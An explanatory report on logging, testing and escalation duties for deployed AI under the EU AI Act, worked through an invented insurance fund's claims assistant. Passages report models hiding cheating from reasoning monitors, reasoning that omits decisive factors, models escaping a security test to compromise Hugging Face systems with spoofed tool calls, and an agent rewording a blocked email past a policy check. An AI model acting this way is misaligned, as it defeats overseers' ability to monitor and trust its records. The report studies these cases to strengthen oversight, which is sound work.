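# Minimum duties for deployed AI systems: logging, challenge testing, incident response and escalation

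## What minimum duties are and who must meet them

A minimum duty is a requirement that every covered organisation must meet. For deployed AI systems, meaning those in real use, four such duties recur in law and guidance. An organisation must record what its system does (logging), deliberately try to make it fail (challenge testing), prepare for failures and report the serious ones (incident response), and pass sensitive cases to a person with the authority to decide them (escalation). *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes regulators as having converged on this kind of governance after release. According to the same paper, researchers have rarely checked whether the resulting obligations are triggered when a deployed system harms someone.

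Besides setting minimum duties, regulators can use bans, licences, liability and voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists. One is social scoring, which is unlawful however thoroughly the system is logged. Licensing requires official permission before an activity starts. The AI Act mostly doesn't require this. Outside assessors have a role for biometric systems, but most other uses on its high-risk list need only the supplier's own check. Under liability rules, a court can order payment to an injured person after the harm, but that person must first find out that an AI system played a part. A voluntary commitment, such as the Commission's AI Pact, binds only the organisations that sign up.

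The use of an AI system remains lawful under a minimum duty. The duty applies before anyone is hurt, and it covers all firms, including reluctant ones. It also supports other policy tools. For example, courts need records to settle liability, and those records may not exist without a logging duty. However, an organisation can meet every minimum duty and still run a bad system.

### Why testing before release is not enough

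An AI system that passes its safety test before release may be quite different a year later, because its uses, users, connected tools and underlying model can all change.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several hypothetical cases. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department later uses the system to help decide promotions, and feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, though nobody had validated it on such data. In a variant, the retailer changes nothing, but the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version and the accuracy of the rankings shifts. In another case, a supplier adds tools to a general-purpose assistant, making it an agent, a system that takes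 actions such as sending email or changing records. Once inside a company's information systems, the agent may contribute to hiring or other high-risk work that no one deployed it to do.

An AI system that works well with one group of users can fail with another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. The first attempt lost money, but a later version with better models and oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

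Repeating the supplier's test after each change can still miss problems, and CERRE's hospital case is the best example. System A scores patients' risk before surgery, and System C, from another vendor, uses that score to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The vendor of System A releases a routine update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something different from those System C was validated on, so its alarms may get worse. Because System C itself has not changed, nobody has a reason to retest it, and only someone monitoring its alarms in use would notice if they did get worse.

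Testing before release is still useful. The first assessment provides a baseline for judging later changes, and a supplier can declare in advance which updates it plans to make. But NIST, the US standards institute, calls monitoring after deployment crucial because AI systems behave variably and unpredictably. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the AI Act on the same grounds. In their view, it rests on the tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risk afterwards. Those assumptions are least reliable for agents.

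### Who can see and change what

The following sections use an invented example. A public health insurance fund in an EU country uses an AI assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month and drafts decisions on whether to pay for treatment. The fund bought the assistant from a software vendor, which built it on another company's general-purpose language model.

The vendor is the "provider" under the AI Act, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The fund is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A person using AI for purely private purposes has no deployer's duties (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The regulator is usually a national market surveillance authority, a type of body that also polices unsafe products. Standards bodies turn the law's general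 wording into technical specifications. Once the EU's Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

In the invented supply chain, sight and control divide roughly like this:

| Who | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own training and test results; such traffic as its contracts let it keep | The model, its built-in safeguards, the retirement of old versions |
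| Vendor (provider) | The assistant's design, its tests, the logs it hosts | Instructions to the model, connected tools, the choice of model |
| Fund (deployer) | Claim files, final decisions, complaints and appeals | Settings, staffing, which cases the assistant handles, whether it runs at all |
| Market surveillance authority | Documents and records that it requests | Nothing directly; it can order others to correct or withdraw the system |
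| Standards body | Experts' drafts and comments, but no individual system | The technical standard |
| Insured person | Their own conversation and decision letter | Nothing, beyond complaining or appealing |

The fund may see that the assistant keeps refusing a certain treatment, but it cannot retrain the model. The model developer could, but it probably doesn't know about the patients. Duties on a single organisation would therefore leave gaps, and the AI Act aims to link the parties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the provider also gets information from deployers, whose monitoring data feed its own monitoring. The paper proposes giving deployers access to the provider's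 validation and testing procedures, which the provider must already compile and give to a competent authority on request.

A deployer becomes a provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. This is partly why the invented fund keeps the vendor's name on its assistant. If the fund had bought a general chatbot and used it for claims, it would have become the provider. The chatbot's maker would then normally have to give the fund documentation, an account of known failure modes and technical access for testing. The maker would not have this obligation if it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system, and a cautious maker has good reason to specify this.

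### How the four duties depend on each other

Suppose a staff member at the invented fund searches the logs and finds forty draft refusals that each ignored the later pages of a long scanned letter from the patient's doctor. The fund treats this as an incident, stops using the assistant for such claims and informs the vendor. The vendor writes new tests that place the decisive fact on different pages of the letter, and finds that errors rise sharply when that fact appears after page ten. The fund therefore escalates any claim with an attachment of more than ten pages straight to a case handler. The log records each handler's decision and reasons, so the fund can later check whether ten pages was the right threshold.

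Removing any one duty weakens the others. If the logs had left out attachments, the forty refusals would have looked unrelated. Without the tests, the fund would have had to guess at a trigger or send every claim to a person.

The AI Act relies on connections of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must monitor its system, and must suspend use and alert others without undue delay when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns such provisions into practical questions about how much time passed between the first log entry that flagged a risk and the entry recording the suspension, and when someone first saw a possible causal link between the system and the harm. Without logs, an organisation that acted promptly might be unable to prove it.

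Logs do not capture everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may be unable to adequately monitor some relevant information, including context that users supply, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. Deployers will learn of some incidents only because a patient complains.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans systems at the highest level and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, the next level down. The third level covers systems with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and the fourth covers everything else. General-purpose models have separate rules.

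Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its role in a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because of its intended use. Annex I lists the product laws, and Annex III lists the uses across eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. For high-risk systems, Articles 9 and 15 cover testing and robustness, Article 12 covers logging, Article 14 covers human oversight and Article 73 covers reports of serious incidents. These duties fall mainly on the provider. Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties.

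As of December 2026 the main high-risk requirements do not yet apply. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Systems already in use on the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exception appears in the paragraph on systems already in use, so a public body that introduces a new system in 2028 should not count on having until 2030, although the law firm Cooley gives that year as the new deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems generally. The invented fund's assistant is already running and could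 in theory wait until 2030. But it uses another company's model, and replacing that model might well count as a significant change, so the fund is working towards December 2027.

Other rules already apply to the fund. The AI Act's bans are in force, as is the duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made solely by automated means. It also requires organisations to report personal data breaches and to carry out an impact assessment for high-risk processing.

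Outside the EU, minimum duties depend heavily on whom each rule binds. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to report incidents. A hospital or insurer that only uses such a model has no reporting duty under these laws. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which deployers can also follow, calls for continuous monitoring and controlled shutdown of failing systems, but it is voluntary.

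### Value-sensitive uses

Some AI outputs are factually right or wrong, such as the date a claim arrived. Others depend on a judgement about someone's welfare, rights or contested values, such as whether an operation is worth its risks for a frail patient, or how to answer a person who writes that life has become pointless. "Value-sensitive use" here means a use of the second kind. The term does not appear in any statute, so lawyers have to bring such uses under other legal categories.

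The main list is the AI Act's *Annex III*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. It includes school admissions, hiring and dismissal, public benefits, emergency triage, asylum claims and assistance to judges. The GDPR's safeguards apply to fully automated decisions. The AI Act bans a few value-sensitive uses, such as systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

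Annex III only loosely matches the cases that need a person. It includes safety components in the supply of water and gas, where the right output is largely an engineering question, and omits cases that plainly involve someone's welfare. Point 5(c) covers health insurance, but only risk assessment and pricing, and the European Commission's *Essential Services* examples place the handling of health insurance claims outside it. A private insurer's system for refusing to pay for an operation may thus fall outside the high-risk rules while a public fund's does not, though the patient would see little difference. An organisation that escalates only what the statute lists will miss some of the cases where a person is most needed.

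### Does the invented fund fall under Annex III?

The relevant entry, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. These systems are included because applicants typically depend on the benefits and are vulnerable in relation to the authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*.

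The fund has to be a public authority or act for one, but the Act does not define "public authority". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) draw on case law of the EU's Court of Justice, under which the term includes public-law bodies that the state set up and only the state can dissolve. The invented fund is such a body. The guidelines also list healthcare services and sickness benefits among the essential benefits, and they treat point 5(a) as covering outright denial, although its wording does not mention it.

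The fund's assistant does not fall outside the high-risk category just because it only drafts. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk even though a person decides. Narrow preparatory tasks can qualify for an exemption. A tool that only summarised medical reports could be exempt if the case handler reviewed the relevant information before deciding. The fund's assistant does more than prepare information, because it proposes the outcome.

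So the assistant is a high-risk system. The guidelines are still a draft, and the final version could treat borderline cases differently, but a system that drafts decisions on paying for treatment closely fits what point 5(a) describes. As a public authority, the fund must also check that the assistant is in the EU's database of high-risk systems, and may not use it if it is not.

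## What a logging duty requires to be recorded

Most software already keeps logs. A server typically records when each request arrived, how long the response took and whether an error occurred, and engineers use these entries to keep the service running. At the invented fund, such a technical log would show nothing unusual about the forty faulty draft refusals, because the assistant responded within seconds and reported no error.

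A behavioural log is an automatic record of what a system received, produced and did, and under whose authority. For each of the forty claims, the log would contain the letter as the assistant read it, the draft refusal, and the name of the case handler who accepted or changed the draft.

Logs record events. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard (prEN 18229-1) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event as a change of any state or set of circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. If the fund's rules require a handler to sign off every refusal, a refusal letter that goes out unsigned is an event. A system that records only completed steps would have no entry for it, so the vendor would have to program a check for the missing signature.

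### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the AI Act is binding law, though for uses like the fund's it applies only from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. Notes that staff write afterwards don't satisfy this requirement, and neither does a log that runs only during a trial period. Because it concerns the system's design, the requirement falls on the vendor.

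The system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may lead to the system presenting a risk, or to a substantial modification of it;
- helping the provider monitor the system after release;
- letting the deployer monitor the system in operation.

At the invented fund, a sudden rise in draft refusals for one cancer drug could indicate a risk, and a change of language model could indicate a substantial modification. The vendor might compare error rates across its customers. The fund would want to know how often its handlers overrule the assistant.

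Article 12 lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. These systems recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system checked, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. An investigator could use these fields to examine a false match, but they would be little help with a missed match because the list doesn't include input that produced no match.

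The law requires every other high-risk system to have a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but does not list the fields to record. This makes some sense, because a list that suited both a benefits assistant and a gas-network controller would be very short. But it also lets a vendor record little at first and defend that choice later. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

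### How the draft standards select events

Two standards are meant to turn Article 12's general wording into a method. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international specification for AI logging, and prEN 18229-1 builds on it and relates it to the AI Act. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) describes this division as deliberate, since it avoids parallel work at the international and European levels.

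Neither standard is finished. In autumn 2026 Zhao listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft and prEN 18229-1 as under approval. Their catalogue entries give planned publication dates of 14 June 2027 and 30 May 2027 respectively, about six months before the duty starts for Annex III uses. The European standard could move faster than usual because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two bodies drafting it, have decided that AI standards can skip the final formal vote if the consultation has a positive outcome. Comments from that consultation would then have to wait for the next version. For now, following the drafts gives a vendor no presumption of compliance.

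Both drafts start from risk. Under prEN 18229-1, the provider identifies hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a possible source of harm, and decides how much traceability the system needs. Extra requirements depend on the characteristics of the harm. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute it. The draft also has separate headings for events related to hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring and the deployer's monitoring.

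The version of ISO/IEC 24970 that CEN circulated as *Artificial intelligence* (2025) splits the choice of what to record into three decisions: which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events it should log. The provider must consider risk in each decision, and must explain and justify the criteria in its technical documentation. Log entries can come from ordinary operation, automated monitoring (such as a check for unusual inputs) or human intervention.

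Suppose the invented fund's vendor applies this method. One hazardous situation is that the assistant wrongly proposes to refuse urgent surgery, which could cause irreversible harm. A possible cause is that the assistant reads only part of the evidence. The vendor therefore has to make partial reading detectable, perhaps by having the system compare the number of pages received with the number passed to the model, so that it can log any mismatch.

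The method depends on the provider thinking of the hazard, and few vendors would have thought of page ten. The ISO/IEC draft states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log.

A vendor could also follow the international draft too narrowly. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrotechnical association, describes the information to log as mainly error codes and messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and identifiers. This information suits a system that crashes, but a fluent, mistaken refusal produces no error code, so the vendor would catch it only by taking the risk analysis seriously. The final text may differ from the draft VDE summarised.

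### What an agent's record needs

An agent needs a fuller record than a system that only produces text, because it makes changes in other systems. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording every action that a policy might cover, including tool calls, database queries, file operations, approvals and handoffs to other agents. The agent report accompanying the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to record inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. Both are proposals, and Article 12 does not require the fields below.

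| Field | In the invented fund's log | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| System and model version | The assistant's release number and the exact model that ran | Whether an update preceded the errors |
| Request | The claim and the instruction to draft a decision | Whether the assistant did the task it was given |
| Retrieved data | The pages it read and the version of the coverage rule it used | What evidence it had, and whether the rule was still in force |
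| Tool call with arguments | "Send letter", with the recipient and the attached file | What exactly it tried to do |
| Permission | A handler's approval of that letter for that recipient | Who authorised the action, and within what limits |
| Result | Letter sent, or an error from the mailing service | Whether the action took effect |
| Time | When each step happened | Whether the approval came before the action |
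| Linking identifier | The same claim number on every entry | Which entries belong to one decision |

Developers often leave the arguments of a tool call out of the log. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, an auditor can't reconstruct what happened. Zhao notes that an internet standards draft on agent authorisation sets seven minimum audit fields, which cover the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. But guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for logging such details.

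An organisation may request a model by its general name and receive a particular dated release, so the requested name may not identify the version used. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a session log with useful separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used, but both are optional. The field for the model used should be compulsory for a system that helps to decide on medical treatment. Kainan and Hershman work for the software company JFrog, and their paper describes a design without reporting results from its use.

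In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe how two of the fields went wrong in a real deployment, where they used agents to check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The store from which the agents retrieved their rules still contained an outdated policy, so the system kept demanding extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The system also logged its tool calls, but nobody could trace them to the decisions they had served. Fixing this meant adding a case number to every call, which required changing the interface of each tool. Both problems were found through internal audit or observation in use, not through attack testing.

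A log that records each action separately can still be misleading. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email with a person's approval. A policy check had blocked an earlier version, and the agent had changed the wording and tried again, but the log omits this. Without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get round the policy.

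Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the log cannot show whether the system followed the rule, however many other events it holds. For example, a log with no approval field cannot show that anyone approved an action.

The drawbacks of fuller logging include slower systems and larger stores of sensitive data. The slowdown may be the smaller problem, since Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a control that checked each action before it ran and kept a tamper-evident record.

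### Checking a claim against the records

Organisations make claims about their agents to customers, auditors and regulators. Even good log fields are useful only if someone knows which claim to check against them. In Zhao's worked example, which uses made-up records for teaching, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as worded, because it gives no time period and leaves unclear whether a click in a chat window counts as approval.

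For Zhao, a claim is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and period it covers;
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out. A grant is a recorded permission that must name the recipient and the attachment's digital fingerprint, which changes if the file changes. The claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

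The agent logs its actions, the authorisation server logs the permissions it grants, and the mail gateway logs the messages it delivers. An auditor can use these records to reach one of three verdicts.

The logs show that one email met the policy. The agent's log lists a grant for it, and the server's log shows that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and file at 10:02:11. The gateway delivered the email four seconds later. To support the claim about March, the auditor would need the logs to agree in the same way for every such email, and evidence that the gateway's log missed none.

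Another email, sent to a press address, is enough on its own to **contradict** the whole claim. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface but no grant. The server's log is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant either. The user may well have meant to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant.

A third email is **undecidable** because the agent's log lists no grant for it and the server's records for that hour were lost in a storage migration. The auditor can't tell whether the approval is missing or only the record of it. A screenshot showing that the approval step was switched on would not help, because a setting shows what should happen, not which emails went out.

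The third verdict keeps an auditor from treating a missing record as evidence for or against a violation. It also identifies the missing record, so the firm knows what to keep in future. Zhao also proves that the agent's own log can never support such a claim by itself. The agent could have sent only approved emails in March, or it could also have sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, so no sound rule can return "supported" from it.

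Zhao has not tested the method on a real agent, and it works best for rules that a computer can check. For example, "discloses no identifying information" is much harder to check from records than "has a grant".

The invented fund might claim that a case handler reviews every refusal. To make that claim auditable, it would specify the period and the review policy, then compare the assistant's log with the handlers' decisions in the claims system and the mailing service's list of letters. A perfect match would show that a handler approved each refusal before it went out, but not that the handler had read the doctor's letter.

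*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that when people and AI systems share high-risk work, many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss these failures. The fund could record which pages a handler opened and whether they changed the draft. That would help to find rubber-stamping, but it would also mean monitoring staff closely, and opening a page doesn't prove that the handler read it.

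### When sector law requires more

Article 12 is about risk and monitoring. Some sector laws also require an organisation to explain a decision to the person it affects, which takes a more detailed record.

American lenders are the clearest case. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons. As Guda and colleagues explain, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible federal agency, warned lenders using AI not to pick a reason from the standard checklist unless it was the real reason for the refusal. The agency withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the requirement is part of Regulation B, and amendments in 2026 left it unchanged.

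Suppose a lender's agent refuses an applicant because of a mismatched address, but the letter blames low income. The letter is inaccurate even if the refusal was justified. To write an accurate letter, the lender has to know which documents the system retrieved, which factors it took from them and how those factors led to the outcome. This is difficult when one agent fetches the documents, another interprets them and a third assembles the result. Guda and colleagues found that logging each model's calls was not enough and that they also had to record the messages between agents. None of the agent frameworks in their deployment produced a suitable record for each decision without extra work. They studied a single deployment, which they built themselves, so their findings show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

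### Whether to log a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text does not necessarily explain the decision. Bengio and colleagues recommend logging it, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved. They also describe Google's approach of logging intermediate reasoning steps where feasible. Kainan and Hershman include the chain of thought among the events in a session log. Article 12 does not mention the chain of thought.

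Experiments show that a plausible chain of thought can omit the factor that decided the answer, which is good reason not to take it at face value. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and looked for cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

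A model's written reasoning can still be useful. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only its actions. But when they trained a model heavily against suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. Logged reasoning can therefore help investigators find misconduct, but it is weak evidence that none occurred.

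Even the parts of a transcript that look factual may need checking. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the limits of a security test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The reviewers found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Comparing the transcript with the tool's own record would be a sensible precaution.

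The invented fund should keep the reasoning text if the model developer supplies it, but label it as model output and store it separately from the records of what happened. If the text for a refused claim includes "the letter does not support surgery", an investigator still can't tell from it whether the assistant read page twelve. The investigator can check that in the retrieved-data field, and can rerun the claim with page twelve moved to the front to test whether its position made a difference. The fund shouldn't paste the model's reasoning into a refusal letter as the reason for the decision, because the handler who signs the letter needs a reason they have checked against the file.

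## Whether logs can be trusted, how long they are kept and who may read them

At the invented fund, the vendor hosts the assistant's log, so if a patient disputes a refusal, the company that may be at fault can edit the main evidence. The vendor's software may also have failed to record something, which needs a different remedy.

### How a hash chain works

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each log entry stores the fingerprint of the previous entry. The table shows three entries for one claim, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

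| Entry | What it records | Previous entry's fingerprint | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant reads pages 1 to 10 of the doctor's letter | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | The assistant drafts a refusal | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | A case handler approves the refusal | 9c07 | b25e |

Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from everything the entry stores, including the previous entry's fingerprint. Suppose someone at the vendor changes "pages 1 to 10" in entry 1 to "pages 1 to 14" after a complaint. Entry 1 now has a different fingerprint, perhaps 71d3, but entry 2 still stores the original, 4f1a. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will find the mismatch.

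A more careful forger would put 71d3 into entry 2, which changes that entry's fingerprint, and then update entry 3 to match. The three entries would be consistent again. The only remaining sign would be that entry 3's fingerprint was no longer b25e, which people outside the vendor could notice only if one of them had kept a copy of b25e. Such a copy, called a checkpoint, also protects the end of the log. If the vendor deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match, and only someone who holds b25e can tell that a later entry existed.

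*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a chained log for AI agents that publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain. In the paper's tests, the log detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry, and publishing the checkpoints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. A blockchain is useful when the parties haven't agreed on anyone neutral to hold the checkpoints. If they have, a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler, according to the paper. The vendor could send such a service the latest fingerprint every hour.

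A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the outside party received it. Someone who takes over the logging computer can rewrite any entry made since the last checkpoint and add false ones from then on.

### Unaltered logs can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the system wrote them, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. Hash chains and checkpoints protect integrity, but Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. Numbering the entries helps a little. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the developer of a logging tool, points out that a log with entries 0 and 2 is visibly missing entry 1. But if the software never creates an entry for an event, the next entry takes that number and the log shows no gap.

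Zhao cites an experiment on this difference from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It concerns the harness, the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and normally writes the log. The researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log kept by the harness flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

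Researchers modified the harness of a coding agent called aider. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The harness also computed a hash chain over its log, and the chain verified in all 28 runs. A separate process, which the harness could not control, kept its own ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. The researchers compared the two records, classing anything missing from the log as an omission and anything that appeared only in the log as a fabrication or an alteration.

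The hash chain's score of zero is unsurprising, because a chain computed over false entries can only show that nobody has changed them since. The ledger's perfect score is weak evidence by itself, since the researchers knew in advance what they had falsified. A later test is more convincing because Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before the logs existed. The ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. But the comparison may need a lot of tuning. In an earlier test, it wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs under the exemptions planned in advance, mostly because of one harmless feature of how runs end.

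Logs can also lose content even when no one is dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs of SWE-agent, another coding agent in the study, the logs lacked tool calls that the model had made, although the software was unmodified. For example, when the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs still looked orderly. The invented fund is probably more likely to encounter a fault like this than a deliberate forgery.

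Careful reading would not reliably find such problems. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each, then had three people read each altered or original log and decide by majority whether it had been changed. The readers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% and wrongly suspected 5%. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a log that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. The fund would therefore have to ask its vendor for an independent record. The experiments covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, so detection rates for a claims assistant might be quite different.

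### What an independent record can reveal

Reconciliation means checking a log against a record that the agent does not write. In another part of Zhao's email example, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor knows which email to ask about, but can't tell who sent it unless the gateway also recorded which program connected to it.

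The invented fund already has suitable records of letters in its mailing service, decisions in its claims system and payments at its bank. Every night, it could match the claim numbers in these records with those in the assistant's log and look for entries missing from either side. A letter with no log entry would suggest that the log is incomplete, while a log entry with no letter would suggest a failed delivery or a false entry.

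Some things would remain invisible:

- **Actions outside every recorded route.** If a handler copies a draft into a private email account, neither the assistant's log nor the mailing service will show it.
- **Steps inside the system.** The mailing service has no information about which pages the assistant read. Checking that would require a ledger of the traffic between the assistant and its model, like the one in *Hearsay*.
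- **False information that reaches every record.** If a scanner captures only ten pages of a fourteen-page letter, the log and the model traffic will both show ten.

Dai and colleagues tested what happens when a model and the ledger of its traffic receive the same false information. In 14 runs, their software was set to rewrite any failing test result as a pass before it reached either one. The ledger also recorded each program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to rewrite. At the fund, a page count from the post room could serve as the same kind of check.

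Whoever runs the independent ledger could rewrite it too, but the model developer may hold another copy to check it against. Dai and colleagues retrieved one developer's stored records of 708 model calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. The fund could ask for such copies in its contract, though a third company would then keep patients' data.

### How long organisations must keep logs

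The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, which Osborne Clarke reproduces with the 2026 amendments, covers providers, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's page, covers deployers. Financial institutions already subject to internal governance rules under EU law keep the logs with their other regulatory records. These duties apply to uses like the fund's from December 2027.

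In the invented example, the fund may have no logs "under its control" to keep if the vendor hosts them and the fund can only view them on a screen. Its contract should require the vendor to supply regular copies, and to hand over all the logs if the contract ends. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI system in question and that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

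Keeping logs for six months is enough for harms that people notice quickly, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, but too short for many medical harms. Suppose the fund refuses surgery in January and deletes its logs after six months. In October a scan shows that the patient's condition has become inoperable, and a lawyer requests the records the following summer. The claim file still contains the doctor's letter and the refusal, but nobody can establish which pages the assistant read. The fund may also need more than six months of cases to recognise a pattern in errors that affect one claim in several thousand.

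The provider must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years after release. An investigator in the lawyer's case could therefore read how the assistant was supposed to work, but not what it did with this letter.

An organisation that deletes all its logs after six months does not necessarily comply, because the period must also suit the system's purpose. Six months would be hard to justify for decisions about medical treatment. The draft logging standard's rule on irreversible harm could also require a longer period. The fund could sensibly keep the log of each refusal until the time limits for appeals and court claims have passed, and delete conversations about opening hours or lost membership cards after six months.

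### The burden of keeping sensitive data

Storing the logs costs little. If each conversation takes 30 kilobytes, the fund's 200,000 conversations a month produce 6 gigabytes of logs, or 36 gigabytes in six months. Ten years of logs would take 720 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. These figures cover only text, but the scanned letters are already in the claim files and the log can refer to them by fingerprint. An independent ledger would take more space. The one in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, and 2.78 times their size in the form the researchers stored. At the higher rate, the fund would need about another 100 gigabytes for six months.

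The sensitivity of the data is a much greater burden, since six months of logs would contain 1.2 million conversations, many of them about illness. The 2026 law amending the AI Act states that EU data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, an EU-hosted training text, says that meeting the Act's requirements is often necessary for data protection but rarely sufficient.

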